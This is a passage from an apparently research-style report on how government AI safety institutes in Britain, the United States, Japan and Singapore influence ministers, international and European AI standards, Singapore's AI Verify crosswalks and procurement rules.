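|---|---|
| 18 November | The business committee recommends a convention on AI safety and asks for evidence on securing one during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |
| Week before 30 November | Hackers attack the Department for Work and Pensions |
| Saturday 28 November | Burnham speaks to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind |
| Sunday 29 November | Date on the institute's four-page letter |
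| Monday 30 November, 15:14 | Burnham's office announces the four guardrails, a Cabinet committee and a planned "Manchester Compact" |
| 15:24 | His office publishes the letter |
| 19:49 | His office publishes a two-page letter from him to the Liaison Committee |

According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. This advice was cautious, since it left open whether the methods would work and gave no dates.

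Some of this caution disappeared before it reached the public. The Prime Minister's Office first reported Burnham's view, based on conversations with the institute and company leaders, as "it looks like we could be approaching" a point where AI development involves few or no humans. A few paragraphs later, it quoted Burnham as saying that the world is "approaching a dangerous tipping point", without "looks like" or "could". *Burnham* (Self, 2026) kept the "could" in its opening but put the tipping point in its headline. Politicians often drop hedges when they want people to act. If another government's speech used only the unhedged version, an investigator could infer that it came from Burnham and not from the institute.

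The institute's point about the limits of safety methods bears most directly on one of Burnham's four guardrails, human control, under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Those limits are a good reason to want that guardrail, but they also mean developers can't yet prove they meet it. Incident reporting and independent checks are harder to credit to the letter because the business committee had listed both as gaps twelve days earlier. The call for AI to serve good purposes, such as science and medicine, is too general to trace to any one source.

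The Manchester Compact has a similar history. The committee had already linked an international agreement on AI safety to Britain's G20 presidency, and its chair, Byrne, was among those who questioned Burnham on 30 November. Burnham's office might have reached the same idea independently, since a country about to chair the G20 naturally looks for something to agree there. The committee's report shows that the institute was not the only possible source of the idea, though the resemblance does not prove that the Compact came from the report.

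The company leaders also had a documented opportunity to influence the plan. Burnham asked Amodei and Hassabis, whose companies the guardrails would affect, what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were, and "what governments should be doing". His office did not publish their answers. He had not yet spoken to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions explains a different part of the announcement. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, although investigations were continuing. In response, he ordered an investigation, a review of every department's cyber defences, and an amendment committing the government to review whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should cover government services. A warning about self-improving AI would not specifically prompt those measures. The attack may still have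 made Burnham more willing to act on the letter, or the public more willing to hear about it.

The letter cannot have prompted the £500 million in the Budget for AI testing and cyber defences, because the government had announced the money before the letter. Two other items are roles assigned to the institute: publishing proposed standards, and providing the expertise that Burnham offered to other countries.

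The timing suggests that the letter mostly recorded advice the institute had already given. Burnham had designed and named an international agreement and set up a Cabinet committee by Monday afternoon, a day after receiving the four-page letter, so that work probably began before it arrived. His office referred to conversations with the institute "over recent days", and the important briefing probably took place then. He then asked the institute to publish the letter, which gave journalists an expert source for the announcement.

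In that case, the publication served partly to justify a decision with evidence, but the earlier advice may still have mattered. Burnham named the institute as a reason for speaking out, and his account fits the dates. He credited it with influencing his decision to intervene, but not with each of the four guardrails, and the institute shares the credit with at least two company heads.

### The American record

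There is much less evidence about the influence of the American centre's leaders. No reported explanation for the federal AI bills of 2026 credits testimony by a head of US AISI or CAISI.

The centre's rapid turnover of directors in 2026 probably explains part of this, because a committee can't easily question a director about an evaluation if that director has already left. By contrast, the person Byrne chased in September, de Zoete, also testified in October and signed the letter to the Prime Minister in November.

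Congress keeps good records for testing a particular claim. Witnesses usually submit a written statement before the hearing, and members can send them further questions afterwards. A claim that the centre's testimony shaped a bill should therefore come with a date, a named witness and a passage that reappears in the bill or in the committee's report on it. A White House office has reportedly asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, which suggests that the centre's most useful advice now goes to an office that keeps no public transcript.

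### Advice that stays private

Britain's institute probably has most of its influence in private too. It is part of the government, its staff can talk to officials whenever they like, and much of what it learns about unreleased models is confidential. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had given UK AISI their latest models before release, Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested". Outsiders who don't know which models the institute has tested would struggle to find out which results reached a minister.

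Public testimony occasionally reveals private contacts. In February 2026 Narayan gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. According to the uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said in answer to question 100 that UK AISI "often speaks to representatives in Ofcom", the communications regulator, to help it use its powers early in a system's life as well as after release. He didn't identify any finding that UK AISI had passed on, but Ofcom writes codes and guidance under the Online Safety Act, so those documents are a sensible place to look for the institute's methods.

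In the same exchange, Narayan used UK AISI's existence as an argument for leaving the law as it was, which is another way that an institute can matter without anyone using its results. Baroness Chakrabarti had suggested that Britain had no system for approving AI before release. Narayan answered that the government had instead built the capability in UK AISI to assess models before release, and that regulators enforce the law afterwards.

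Private advice is even harder to separate from other work when the adviser holds two jobs. When UK AISI published a report on trends in advanced AI, Computer Weekly quoted Jade Leung as both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. If she told the Prime Minister about a test result, she could have been doing either job. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office makes such conversations easier and even less likely to appear in correspondence between departments.

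Counting meetings in public records is likely to make companies look more influential than the institute. British ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations, but not of meetings with their own officials. A call from the Prime Minister to Amodei or Hassabis can therefore appear in a public log, while a week of briefings from de Zoete would not.

Asking ministers directly also yields limited evidence. On 16 September Byrne wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan replied a week later, confirming that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the previous week. Instead, he enclosed a newspaper article he had published. His reply does not show what officials or the institute had told those colleagues in other ways.

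An investigator can still request documents under the Freedom of Information Act. A department may withhold material about the formulation of policy, but it has to weigh the public interest in releasing it. A request for a dated briefing on a named subject is more likely to succeed than one for everything the institute has sent to ministers. If requests fail, the investigator may have to wait for departments to transfer their historical records to the National Archives, which they normally do within twenty years. The papers of Burnham's new Cabinet committee may therefore not be open until about 2046.

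## Tracing institute work in international standards committees

Standards committees leave more records than private advice to ministers does, including drafts, comments and national votes, but they show most of them only to members. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers how the institutes might contribute, and quotes the standards organisation ISO's definition of a standard as "a formula that describes the best way of doing something". The institutes' evaluators spend much of their time looking for the best way to test a model, so standards are an obvious outlet for their work. The best evidence that they have contributed is a 2025 proposal for an international testing standard, which cites several pieces of institute work. The standard is unfinished, and its draft isn't public.

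### How SC 42 makes a standard

SC 42 is the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI for Britain (BSI, 2023) and ANSI for the United States. Only these bodies vote, so an AI safety institute can't approve or block anything itself.

A project starts with a form that gives the proposed standard's title, scope and purpose and names a project leader. The national bodies vote on the proposal, and if enough of them approve it and offer experts, SC 42 adds the project to its programme. A working group of the national bodies' experts then writes the text with a project editor.

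Next, the national bodies comment and vote on the draft. For a full international standard, this normally includes a vote open to every country in ISO and IEC. A technical specification, which committees use when a subject is still developing, needs only a two-thirds majority within the committee. ISO and IEC then publish and sell the text.

An institute's staff can join a national delegation, serve as editors, or write text for a delegate to submit. They can also work through an organisation with liaison status, which can comment on drafts and attend meetings but cannot vote.

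### Which institutes take part

The Japanese institute, J-AISI, has the best-documented role. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) says that the institute attended SC 42's general meetings in India and Australia. Members of the institute's Standards Team also served as secretaries for the Japanese committee that follows SC 42, and coordinated that committee's review of texts due for a vote.

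That work let them see drafts early and gave them regular contact with the people who decide Japan's votes. But a secretary mostly organises other people's opinions. According to a report summary from J-AISI, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a large public research body, leads the national committee and heads Japan's delegation. J-AISI doesn't claim credit for any clause in an international standard in its own account of the standards work.

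The institute's staff chaired the committees that drafted JIS Q 42005 and JIS Q 42006, the Japanese counterparts of two SC 42 standards. They also met the chair and vice-chair of the European committee, JTC 21, to discuss how its standards were progressing. This work is better evidence that the institute follows international standards than that it shapes them.

Its capacity for standards work may also have shrunk. Its organisation chart from August 2025 included a Standards Team (J-AISI, 2025). By July 2026, the chart had only three teams: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security (J-AISI, 2026). The standards staff may have joined one of these, so the change doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

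In March 2025, NIST in the United States announced its "zero drafts" project to supply standards committees with nearly complete texts. NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments and writes a draft standard. After further comments and revisions, it will offer the result to a standards organisation as a proposal. According to slides by Dunietz, the pilot covers two of the four topics NIST originally suggested: public documentation of models and datasets, and testing and evaluation.

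NIST released the documentation draft in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST's testing draft was still an outline at the end of July. Neither had reached a standards organisation by then, so nothing in the SC 42 texts of that time can have come from the zero drafts.

Later zero drafts may not contain much of CAISI's work either. NIST plans a general framework for testing and has ruled out a focus on specific methods, which the centre's evaluators know most about. It also adjusted its topics to avoid overlap with existing standards projects, so it has less reason to offer a text on a subject that SC 42 already covers. NIST's account of the project doesn't mention CAISI. To credit the centre with part of a zero draft, an investigator would need a named author from the centre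 or a distinctive passage from one of its documents, such as the draft guidance on benchmarks.

For UK AISI, the only evidence is a sentence in the OECD's database of AI policies that lists SC 42 among the bodies through which the institute contributes to standards. The sentence mentions no draft, delegate or meeting. The same database entry dates the institute's change of name to January 2025, a month too early, so it isn't a very careful source.

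Other British bodies do much of the visible standards work. The AI Standards Hub is a partnership of BSI, the Alan Turing Institute and the National Physical Laboratory. The science department has supported it, but UK AISI isn't a partner. According to the Hub, the department also worked with it and BSI to gather views on EN 304 223, a European standard on AI security. UK AISI belonged to that department until 2026, so readers could easily credit the institute with the department's work.

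When the Japanese institute's staff visited Europe to discuss standards and certification, they listed meetings with Britain's representatives to SC 42 and with the Alan Turing Institute, but not with UK AISI. The Japanese institute and UK AISI often meet in other settings, so the absence of a listed meeting is weak evidence that UK AISI had little to do with standards.

In South Korea, it is also hard to tell whether to credit the AI safety institute or its parent body, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness* reports that ETRI proposed SC 42's standard on red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-7, and supplies its editor. ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a record kept by Serbia's standards body, shows that the project had passed its first vote and joined the programme by 15 April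 2025, less than five months after the safety institute opened.

ETRI says it spent more than five years on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of AI testing, so it must have started before any government had an AI safety institute. That earlier work is enough to explain the red teaming proposal. The safety institute's staff may still have contributed to the draft, which the German standards body DIN listed as unfinished in August 2026.

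### From proposal to working draft: ISO/IEC 42119-8

The proposal that cites institute work is for another part of the same series, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. On 20 April 2026, the Singaporean agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG announced that their country had "put forward" the standard (*Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). EnterpriseSG represents Singapore in ISO.

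ISO lists the standard as *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, so a search for titles containing "benchmarking" would miss it. These systems, such as chatbots, produce written answers to written prompts.

National bodies finished voting on Singapore's proposal in June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, although the announcement might also suggest that Singapore made it in April 2026. DIN gives September 2025 as the start of the project and places it in a working group that SC 42 shares with the committee on software engineering. The proposal refers to a joint test from February 2025, and votes on new projects usually last two to three months, so the proposers probably circulated it in March or April 2025.

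| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Release of the Japanese red teaming guide, as dated in the proposal | BSI |
| November 2024 and February 2025 | The international network of institutes runs its joint tests | BSI |
| 10 June 2025 | Vote on the proposal closes | ISS |
| 12 September 2025 | Project begins | DIN |
| 20 April 2026 | Singapore announces the proposal as SC 42 meets there | IMDA and EnterpriseSG |
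| June 2026 | Still at the stage of a newly registered project; the working group has a draft | ISO |

Singapore's claim to have proposed the standard is probably true, although these records don't name the proposer. EnterpriseSG, which would have submitted any Singaporean proposal, was one of the agencies that made the claim. They published it on the first day of a meeting for more than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies, many of whom would have known if it was false. The proposal also cites Moonshot, a Singaporean testing tool.

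It is much less clear that Singapore's AI Safety Institute contributed to the standard. IMDA and EnterpriseSG said that the standard builds on IMDA's own work, including its AI Verify toolkit and a starter kit for testing applications based on language models. They mentioned the institute only near the end of their statement, as part of the country's general commitment to trusted AI. The proposal names neither the toolkit nor the starter kit, though the working group may have used both in its later draft.

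BSI posted the proposal's purpose and scope for public comment in *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, which refers to institutes' work three times. The proposers gave AI safety institutes as their example of governments that use red teaming. They wrote that combining red teaming with other methods, such as benchmarking, was "in line with the practices of AI Safety Institutes", and cited the network's two joint tests and the Japanese guide. They also named Moonshot and UK AISI's Inspect as software tools associated with those practices.

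A standard can be in line with a practice without being based on it. The proposers came closer to naming a basis when they explained why the standard would cover only attacks made through prompts. They left out attacks such as poisoning a model's training data because governments and industry mainly do red teaming with prompts. This is an attributed use of the general practice of institutes and companies, not of any institute's test results.

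The proposers also had to persuade national bodies to vote for a new project. Mentioning governments in several countries made the subject look established, and a proposal that cited only Singaporean tools might have looked like an attempt to export them. The institutes' work may therefore have helped win the vote without affecting the plan for the standard. The proposal also mentions companies' system cards and academic work, so the proposers could have justified much the same scope without the institutes' work.

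The published title and scope of the standard contain no recognisable passage from an institute document. When the draft comes out, the Japanese guide will be the best document to compare it with. The comparison should cover both early versions of the guide, because the institute added detailed procedures and reports from a trial to version 1.10 in March 2025. If the standard repeats an unusual step from those additions, that step could be traced to the guide, since the proposal already shows that the drafters knew the guide.

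Some features of the project will make a match harder to find. The proposers decided not to include technical quantities, such as a minimum number of prompts, which would have been easier to trace than general guidance. They also planned to build on SC 42's work on red teaming and language evaluation, so the drafters and the institutes share several sources.

The subject isn't a close match for UK AISI's main work either. The proposers' list of risks includes false answers, toxic language, bias and leaks of sensitive data. A company could follow the finished standard to test a customer service chatbot without asking whether the underlying model could help someone attack a computer network. The institutes' general methods for designing and recording tests might carry over, but their findings about dangerous capabilities mostly wouldn't.

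### European standards with legal effect

JTC 21, the European committee on AI, works under two regional organisations, CEN and CENELEC. National standards bodies vote there too, and BSI still represents Britain in both. Working groups write a draft, and the national bodies comment and vote on it during the enquiry stage. They normally hold a second vote, called the formal vote, before publication.

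Some of these standards gain a legal effect that SC 42's do not have on their own. The European Commission asks for them in order to support an EU law. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether the published standards accurately reflect the AI Act's requirements, and lists those that do in the EU's Official Journal as harmonised standards. A company that follows a listed standard is then presumed to comply unless the authorities can show otherwise.

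EN 18286, on quality management, has completed this process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, can now use it to show that they have the quality management system the Act requires.

Institute methods have little place in a standard like that, which mainly covers how a company organises its responsibilities, records and checks. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation for member states' officials, describes JTC 21's standards as a way to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. UK AISI and the American centre mostly test general-purpose models, for which companies can use the EU code of practice. The Act allows a harmonised standard for those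 models to replace the code eventually, and the institutes' methods would fit much better in that standard.

Among the current drafts, prEN 18282, on cybersecurity, is a more likely place to find institute work. JTC 21 submitted it to enquiry on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the planned publication date. Its drafters could have used the Japanese institute's 2025 survey of known attacks on AI systems. But the institute compiled that survey from academic papers and other publications, so if both documents list the same attacks, the most likely explanation is a common source.

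The AI Office has no vote in JTC 21, but it belongs to the Commission, which requests the standards and decides whether to list them. The Commission can therefore influence a standard before drafting begins and refuse to give it legal effect once it is finished. There is no public sign that the AI Office has used these powers to bring another government's evaluation methods into the committee.

Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, wrote that the standards would not be ready for the Act's August 2026 deadline, and described heated debates among hundreds of experts over working methods and participation rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, and in 2026 the EU agreed to a delay, which gives institutes more time to offer methods.

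However, CEN and CENELEC had already decided in October 2025 to speed up the work. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure under which a draft that gets a positive result at enquiry skips the formal vote. JTC 21 then saves the enquiry comments for the next version. If an institute first saw such a draft at enquiry and suggested a better test, its suggestion would miss the first version even if every national body liked it. JTC 21 is supposed to start on the next version immediately after publication, so the institute might not have to wait long.

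### What an outsider can't prove

The documents that would show whether an institute influenced ISO/IEC 42119-8 include the working drafts, the experts' comments, the minutes and each country's vote. Without them, an outsider can't establish who wrote a clause or whether an institute's staff argued for it. Nor can an outsider prove that UK AISI had no influence, because its staff may have advised BSI's experts or commented on a draft without anyone publishing the fact.

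Some papers do become public. The Bureau of Indian Standards has posted a proposal form from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 for guidance on the quality of generative AI's output. The form lists one of SC 42's working groups as the proposer and someone with an email address at the engineering company ABB as the project leader. The equivalent form for 42119-8 should show whether Singapore formally proposed it. The form might not show who wrote the proposal, since a national body can submit a text that a company, ministry or institute drafted.

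European committees are also hard for outsiders to examine. According to the European Ombudsman, a group preparing a report on AI standards asked the Commission in late 2024 and early 2025 about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21. Without knowing which experts took part, outsiders can't check whether any came from an institute.

42119-8 will be easier to assess once it is published, because anyone who buys it can check its bibliography for the Japanese guide and compare the two documents' procedures. But published standards seldom explain where each clause came from, and copyright limits how much of the text a researcher can show others. The notice on the final draft of 42119-2 (ISO/IEC, 2025) forbids posting any part of it online without permission, unless an exception applies.

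NIST's zero drafts should be easier to trace because NIST publishes them before any committee starts work. If a later standard keeps an unusual list of questions from the documentation draft, a researcher can compare the two texts and cite the draft's submission to NIST's chosen standards organisation to show how the list reached the standard. That would link the standard to NIST's work, but CAISI would deserve credit only if the list had come from the centre.

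## Singapore's AI Verify and its crosswalks to other frameworks

When Singapore announced its proposed testing standard in April 2026, its agencies said the standard built on AI Verify, a set of checks and software that companies use to assess their own AI systems. Singapore has also helped produce tables, called crosswalks, that match AI Verify's items to those in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. AI Verify is two years older than Singapore's AI safety institute, and the clearest borrowing was by AI Verify from NIST and ISO, so the crosswalks are weak evidence that the institute influenced the American guidance or the international standard.

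### From checklist to report

AI Verify's design goes back to *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (2021), in which Singapore's privacy regulator, PDPC, planned to give each principle testable criteria and each criterion a testing process. On 25 May 2022, PDPC and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and technology, launched a pilot version of AI Verify. They had consulted companies including Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. In June 2023, IMDA published the software's code and launched the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary, to develop the software with industry.

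AI Verify has eleven principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and benefit to society and the environment. For each principle, IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists outcomes, the steps a company should take to achieve them, and the evidence it should keep. For example, a company should tell people that its product uses AI and keep a record of what it told them. The company answers yes, no or not applicable to each check and explains its answer where necessary.

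The software adds technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness (AI Verify Foundation, *AI Verify Primer*, 2023). It can compare a model's error rates across groups of people, estimate how much each input contributed to a decision, or measure how much accuracy falls when someone adds noise to the test data. For example, a loan model's accuracy might fall from 90% with clean data to 75% with noisy data (invented figures).

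The company then combines its answers and test results in a report, using the templates described in AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) covers a mock credit-risk model and gives one of the three answers for each of 85 checks, with space to justify any gaps. Because the report has no pass or fail mark, as the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* points out, a company can publish an honest report about a system that works badly.

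### Later tools and the institute's share in them

The 2022 version worked for models that learn from labelled examples, such as loan models, but not for chatbots. IMDA and the foundation have since built several tools for generative AI. The first, Project Moonshot, combines red teaming with benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with scored answers), according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024). Then, in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, companies that used generative AI had specialist firms test their applications.

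IMDA drew on the pilot for its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the four risks the kit covers: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts written to defeat safeguards. The pilot focused on whole applications because most other testing looked at the safety of the underlying models, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

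Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety* reports that Singapore's AI safety institute was a research centre under another name until May 2024. Its researchers may have helped with AI Verify before then, but only as members of a university centre.

| Part of AI Verify | Date | Published by | What the institute can be credited with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing framework | May 2022 | IMDA and the privacy regulator | Nothing; it did not exist |
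| First NIST crosswalk | October 2023 | IMDA and NIST | Nothing; it did not exist |
| Project Moonshot | 31 May 2024 | IMDA and the foundation | Almost certainly nothing; it was weeks old at most |
| ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk | June 2024 | The foundation | Probably nothing, for the same reason |
| Assurance pilot | February to May 2025 | IMDA and the foundation | Possibly something |
| Updated framework and second NIST crosswalk | May 2025 | IMDA, with the foundation and NIST | Possibly something; IMDA presents the update as its own work |
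| Starter kit for applications | January 2026 | IMDA | Possibly something; known contributors include the cyber security and government technology agencies |
| Starter kit for AI agents | October 2026 | IMDA | Advice, since IMDA consulted it |

The last row has the best evidence. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA developed the kit in consultation with government agencies, more than 20 companies and the institute. The institute had relevant work to contribute. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”* describes a joint exercise in which several countries' institutes tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

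The consultation is a documented channel, but it doesn't show which parts of the kit came from the institute. One of the kit's main ideas is to check how an agent reached a result as well as whether the result was right. *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* also calls for testing the intermediate steps, so the idea could have come from several places. If a method from the joint exercise reappeared in the kit, it would be traceable to that exercise.

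### Who made the crosswalks

NIST's framework groups its recommendations into 19 categories under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, NIST was holding public working groups on the framework when AI Verify came out in 2022, and it began to work with the agency behind AI Verify. The two agencies compared the frameworks item by item and listed the relevant AI Verify checks beside each NIST category. Many checks appear under more than one category. The agencies left out AI Verify's technical tests because NIST's framework has no software to match them with.

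The result, NIST (2023), is a three-page table dated 12 October 2023. For six of the 19 categories, the agencies included items from the "Organisational Considerations" section, which is not one of the eleven principles. Three months later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements of the AI Verify Process* (2024) still marked items in that section as "in development", so the agencies had matched some of NIST's categories to checks that IMDA had not yet written.

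IMDA released the second table, *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, with its updated framework in May 2025. It matches just over 200 actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the AI Risk Management Framework, to AI Verify checks. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists NIST as the provider of the 2023 table and IMDA as the provider of the 2025 one. Japan's entry on the same page names its AI safety institute, but neither of Singapore's entries names Singapore's institute.

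AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) maps AI Verify to the standard ISO/IEC 42001. On the foundation's website, the chair of SC 42, the committee behind the standard, welcomes the mapping as practical support for harmonisation. The crosswalk covers only the controls in the standard's Annex A. The main requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which deal with subjects such as leadership, planning and performance evaluation, according to the certification company NSF's page *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System*. A company seeking certification would have to meet those requirements too, however many AI Verify checks it had completed.

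This table is also out of date. The foundation refers users to item 12.1 of AI Verify for the standard's controls on resources, but the current version of AI Verify stops at section 11.

### One row worked through

Suppose a hospital buys software that reads chest X-rays, and the vendor claims 95% accuracy. Under item 3.13 in the version of AI Verify used for the 2023 crosswalk, a company that uses someone else's model should assess the vendor's claim about its accuracy. The hospital runs the software on 1,000 of its own X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and finds that it is right about 910, or 91%. The hospital keeps the records and answers yes to item 3.13. The answer means only that the hospital did the test. AI Verify sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require the vendor's claim to be true.

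NIST and IMDA matched this check to NIST's GOVERN 6, under which an organisation should have policies and procedures for the risks and benefits of third-party software and data, and for other supply chain issues. The hospital has tested one product once, so it still needs a policy for everything it buys. The policy might cover who approves a supplier, what the contract requires, who owns the data, and what staff do if the vendor changes the software or goes out of business.

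The agencies listed other AI Verify items next to GOVERN 6, including checks on data quality, backup systems and whether a third-party model suits its purpose. If the hospital completed those as well, it would be closer to meeting GOVERN 6, but the crosswalk doesn't show how close. NIST doesn't certify organisations under the framework, so the hospital has to decide when it has done enough.

### Borrowing in the 2025 update

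The crosswalks themselves show only that people can compare the frameworks. Better evidence of influence comes from what IMDA later changed in AI Verify.

Item 12.1 was one of the unwritten items in 2023, when the agencies matched it to GOVERN 1, NIST's category on risk management policies. In 2024 the foundation matched it to the resource controls in ISO/IEC 42001. The 2025 framework has no item 12.1, but it has a new outcome, 9.12, on keeping an inventory of AI systems and the resources they need. The outcome's opening words, "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems", and its closing words, "according to organizational risk priorities", both come from GOVERN 1.6 in NIST's framework. Between these two phrases, IMDA lists data, tooling, system and computing, and human resources, in the same order as the ISO controls.

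The match can be traced because the wording is distinctive and the crosswalks document how it reached AI Verify. IMDA probably noticed the gap while comparing the frameworks and filled it using their wording. But no AI safety institute deserves credit for that wording, because NIST published its framework in January 2023, before US AISI existed, and SC 42 produced the ISO standard.

Another passage in the update may have been influenced by UK AISI. Under checks 4.3.1 and 4.3.2, a company should state what its safeguards have to prevent, plan them, and judge whether they are sufficient. It should also plan how often to reassess them after release and judge whether that plan is sufficient. UK AISI had recommended nearly the same steps in its principles for evaluating safeguards, published in February 2025, less than four months before the update. The idea could have reached IMDA through the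 international network of institutes, but there is no record of that, so the grade is resemblance. A drafting note that named the principles would raise the grade.

Singapore could also have influenced NIST. NIST published drafts of its framework in March and August 2022, before and after AI Verify's launch in May, and was in contact with IMDA. An investigator could check whether anything distinctive from AI Verify first appears in the August draft, though even a clear match would suggest influence by IMDA rather than by the institute.

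### Who uses AI Verify

Published figures on participation come mostly from IMDA and the foundation, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | Members of the foundation in 2024 | Singapore Law Watch |
| More than 30 organisations and 100 people | Participants in the assurance pilot | AI Verify Foundation |
| More than 60 companies | Respondents to the consultation on the first starter kit | IMDA |
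| 5 | Testing firms accredited by October 2026 | Chee |

None of these figures shows how many companies have completed an AI Verify report. A company can join the foundation or comment on a draft without testing anything. The pilot's figure is better evidence of use, but it includes both companies with applications and the firms that tested them, so the number of applications tested may have been well below 30.

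The accreditation scheme gives some of this voluntary guidance practical consequences. In May 2026 the minister announced that the foundation would accredit firms that test AI systems, according to the Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* page gives IMDA's starter kit as an example of the guidelines it uses to judge a firm's competence. This is an attributed use of the kit, but the foundation is IMDA's own subsidiary. Accreditation lasts 12 months, and the foundation warns that accreditation doesn't guarantee the safety of the systems a firm tests. The scheme would matter more if a hospital group or ministry required its suppliers to use an accredited tester.

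The same distinction applies to financial rules. In 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates banks, published its own principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in AI. If a bank tests its loan model for bias, it may be following those principles rather than AI Verify. A financial rule would be good evidence of AI Verify's influence if it required banks to complete particular AI Verify checks.

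IMDA describes AI Verify as consistent with the framework of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), but consistency doesn't show which came first or whether either used the other. ASEAN published its voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024, three months before Singapore had an institute. The guide's four main components are internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management, and communication with stakeholders. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework had the same four in its 2020 edition. This is strong evidence that Singapore influenced the guide, but that edition predates both AI Verify and the institute. ASEAN's 2025 guide on generative AI is a better place to look for the institute's work because the institute existed by then.

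Evidence from outside the region would be stronger still if a foreign regulator accepted an AI Verify report in place of its own paperwork, but a crosswalk doesn't provide for that. NIST will list any user's crosswalk if it is accurate, maps to a free resource and isn't an advertisement. NIST says that a listing doesn't mean it endorses the other framework or that either framework fully covers the other.

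### Cheaper compliance or diplomacy?

Supporters say the crosswalks save companies money. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) said in *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023) that the first crosswalk made the two countries' frameworks "interoperable" and would reduce compliance costs. The Future of Privacy Forum wrote that its practical relevance to organisations active in both countries "cannot be overstated". The savings are plausible, because a company that has already gathered evidence for AI Verify can use the crosswalk to find where the same records would help with NIST's framework, instead of making the comparison itself.

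The saving is probably modest, though. The ministry gave no figure for it, and the hospital example shows how much work can remain after a match. Both frameworks are also voluntary, so a company that finds NIST's too expensive can ignore it, although the foundation said when IMDA released the second crosswalk that it would help businesses "meet their AI safety obligations in both countries". The crosswalk would save more if customers or insurers required both frameworks.

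Good evidence also supports the view that the crosswalks are mainly diplomacy. Singapore and the United States announced the first one, along with a joint group on AI governance, at a meeting in Washington that two Singaporean ministers chaired with the American national security adviser and a State Department envoy. The ministry presented the crosswalk as the first that either government had completed with another country, and neither government had to change a rule to produce it.

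Both views can be right, since a document that governments publish to show goodwill can still save a compliance officer a few days of work. But the second view leaves out the effect on AI Verify itself. IMDA spent years comparing its checks with NIST's and adopted some of NIST's wording. If IMDA compares AI Verify with an institute's evaluation guide in the same detail, the next update to AI Verify would be a good place to look for that institute's influence.

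## Japan's evaluation guides and government purchasing rules

Companies can ignore AI Verify, but they have to meet a government's purchasing rules to win its contracts. Those rules can therefore turn an institute's voluntary advice into a requirement. The clearest example is in Japan, where the Digital Agency, which oversees the government's computer systems, used a guide from the Japanese institute, J-AISI, to write its rules for buying generative AI.

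### What the two guides ask for

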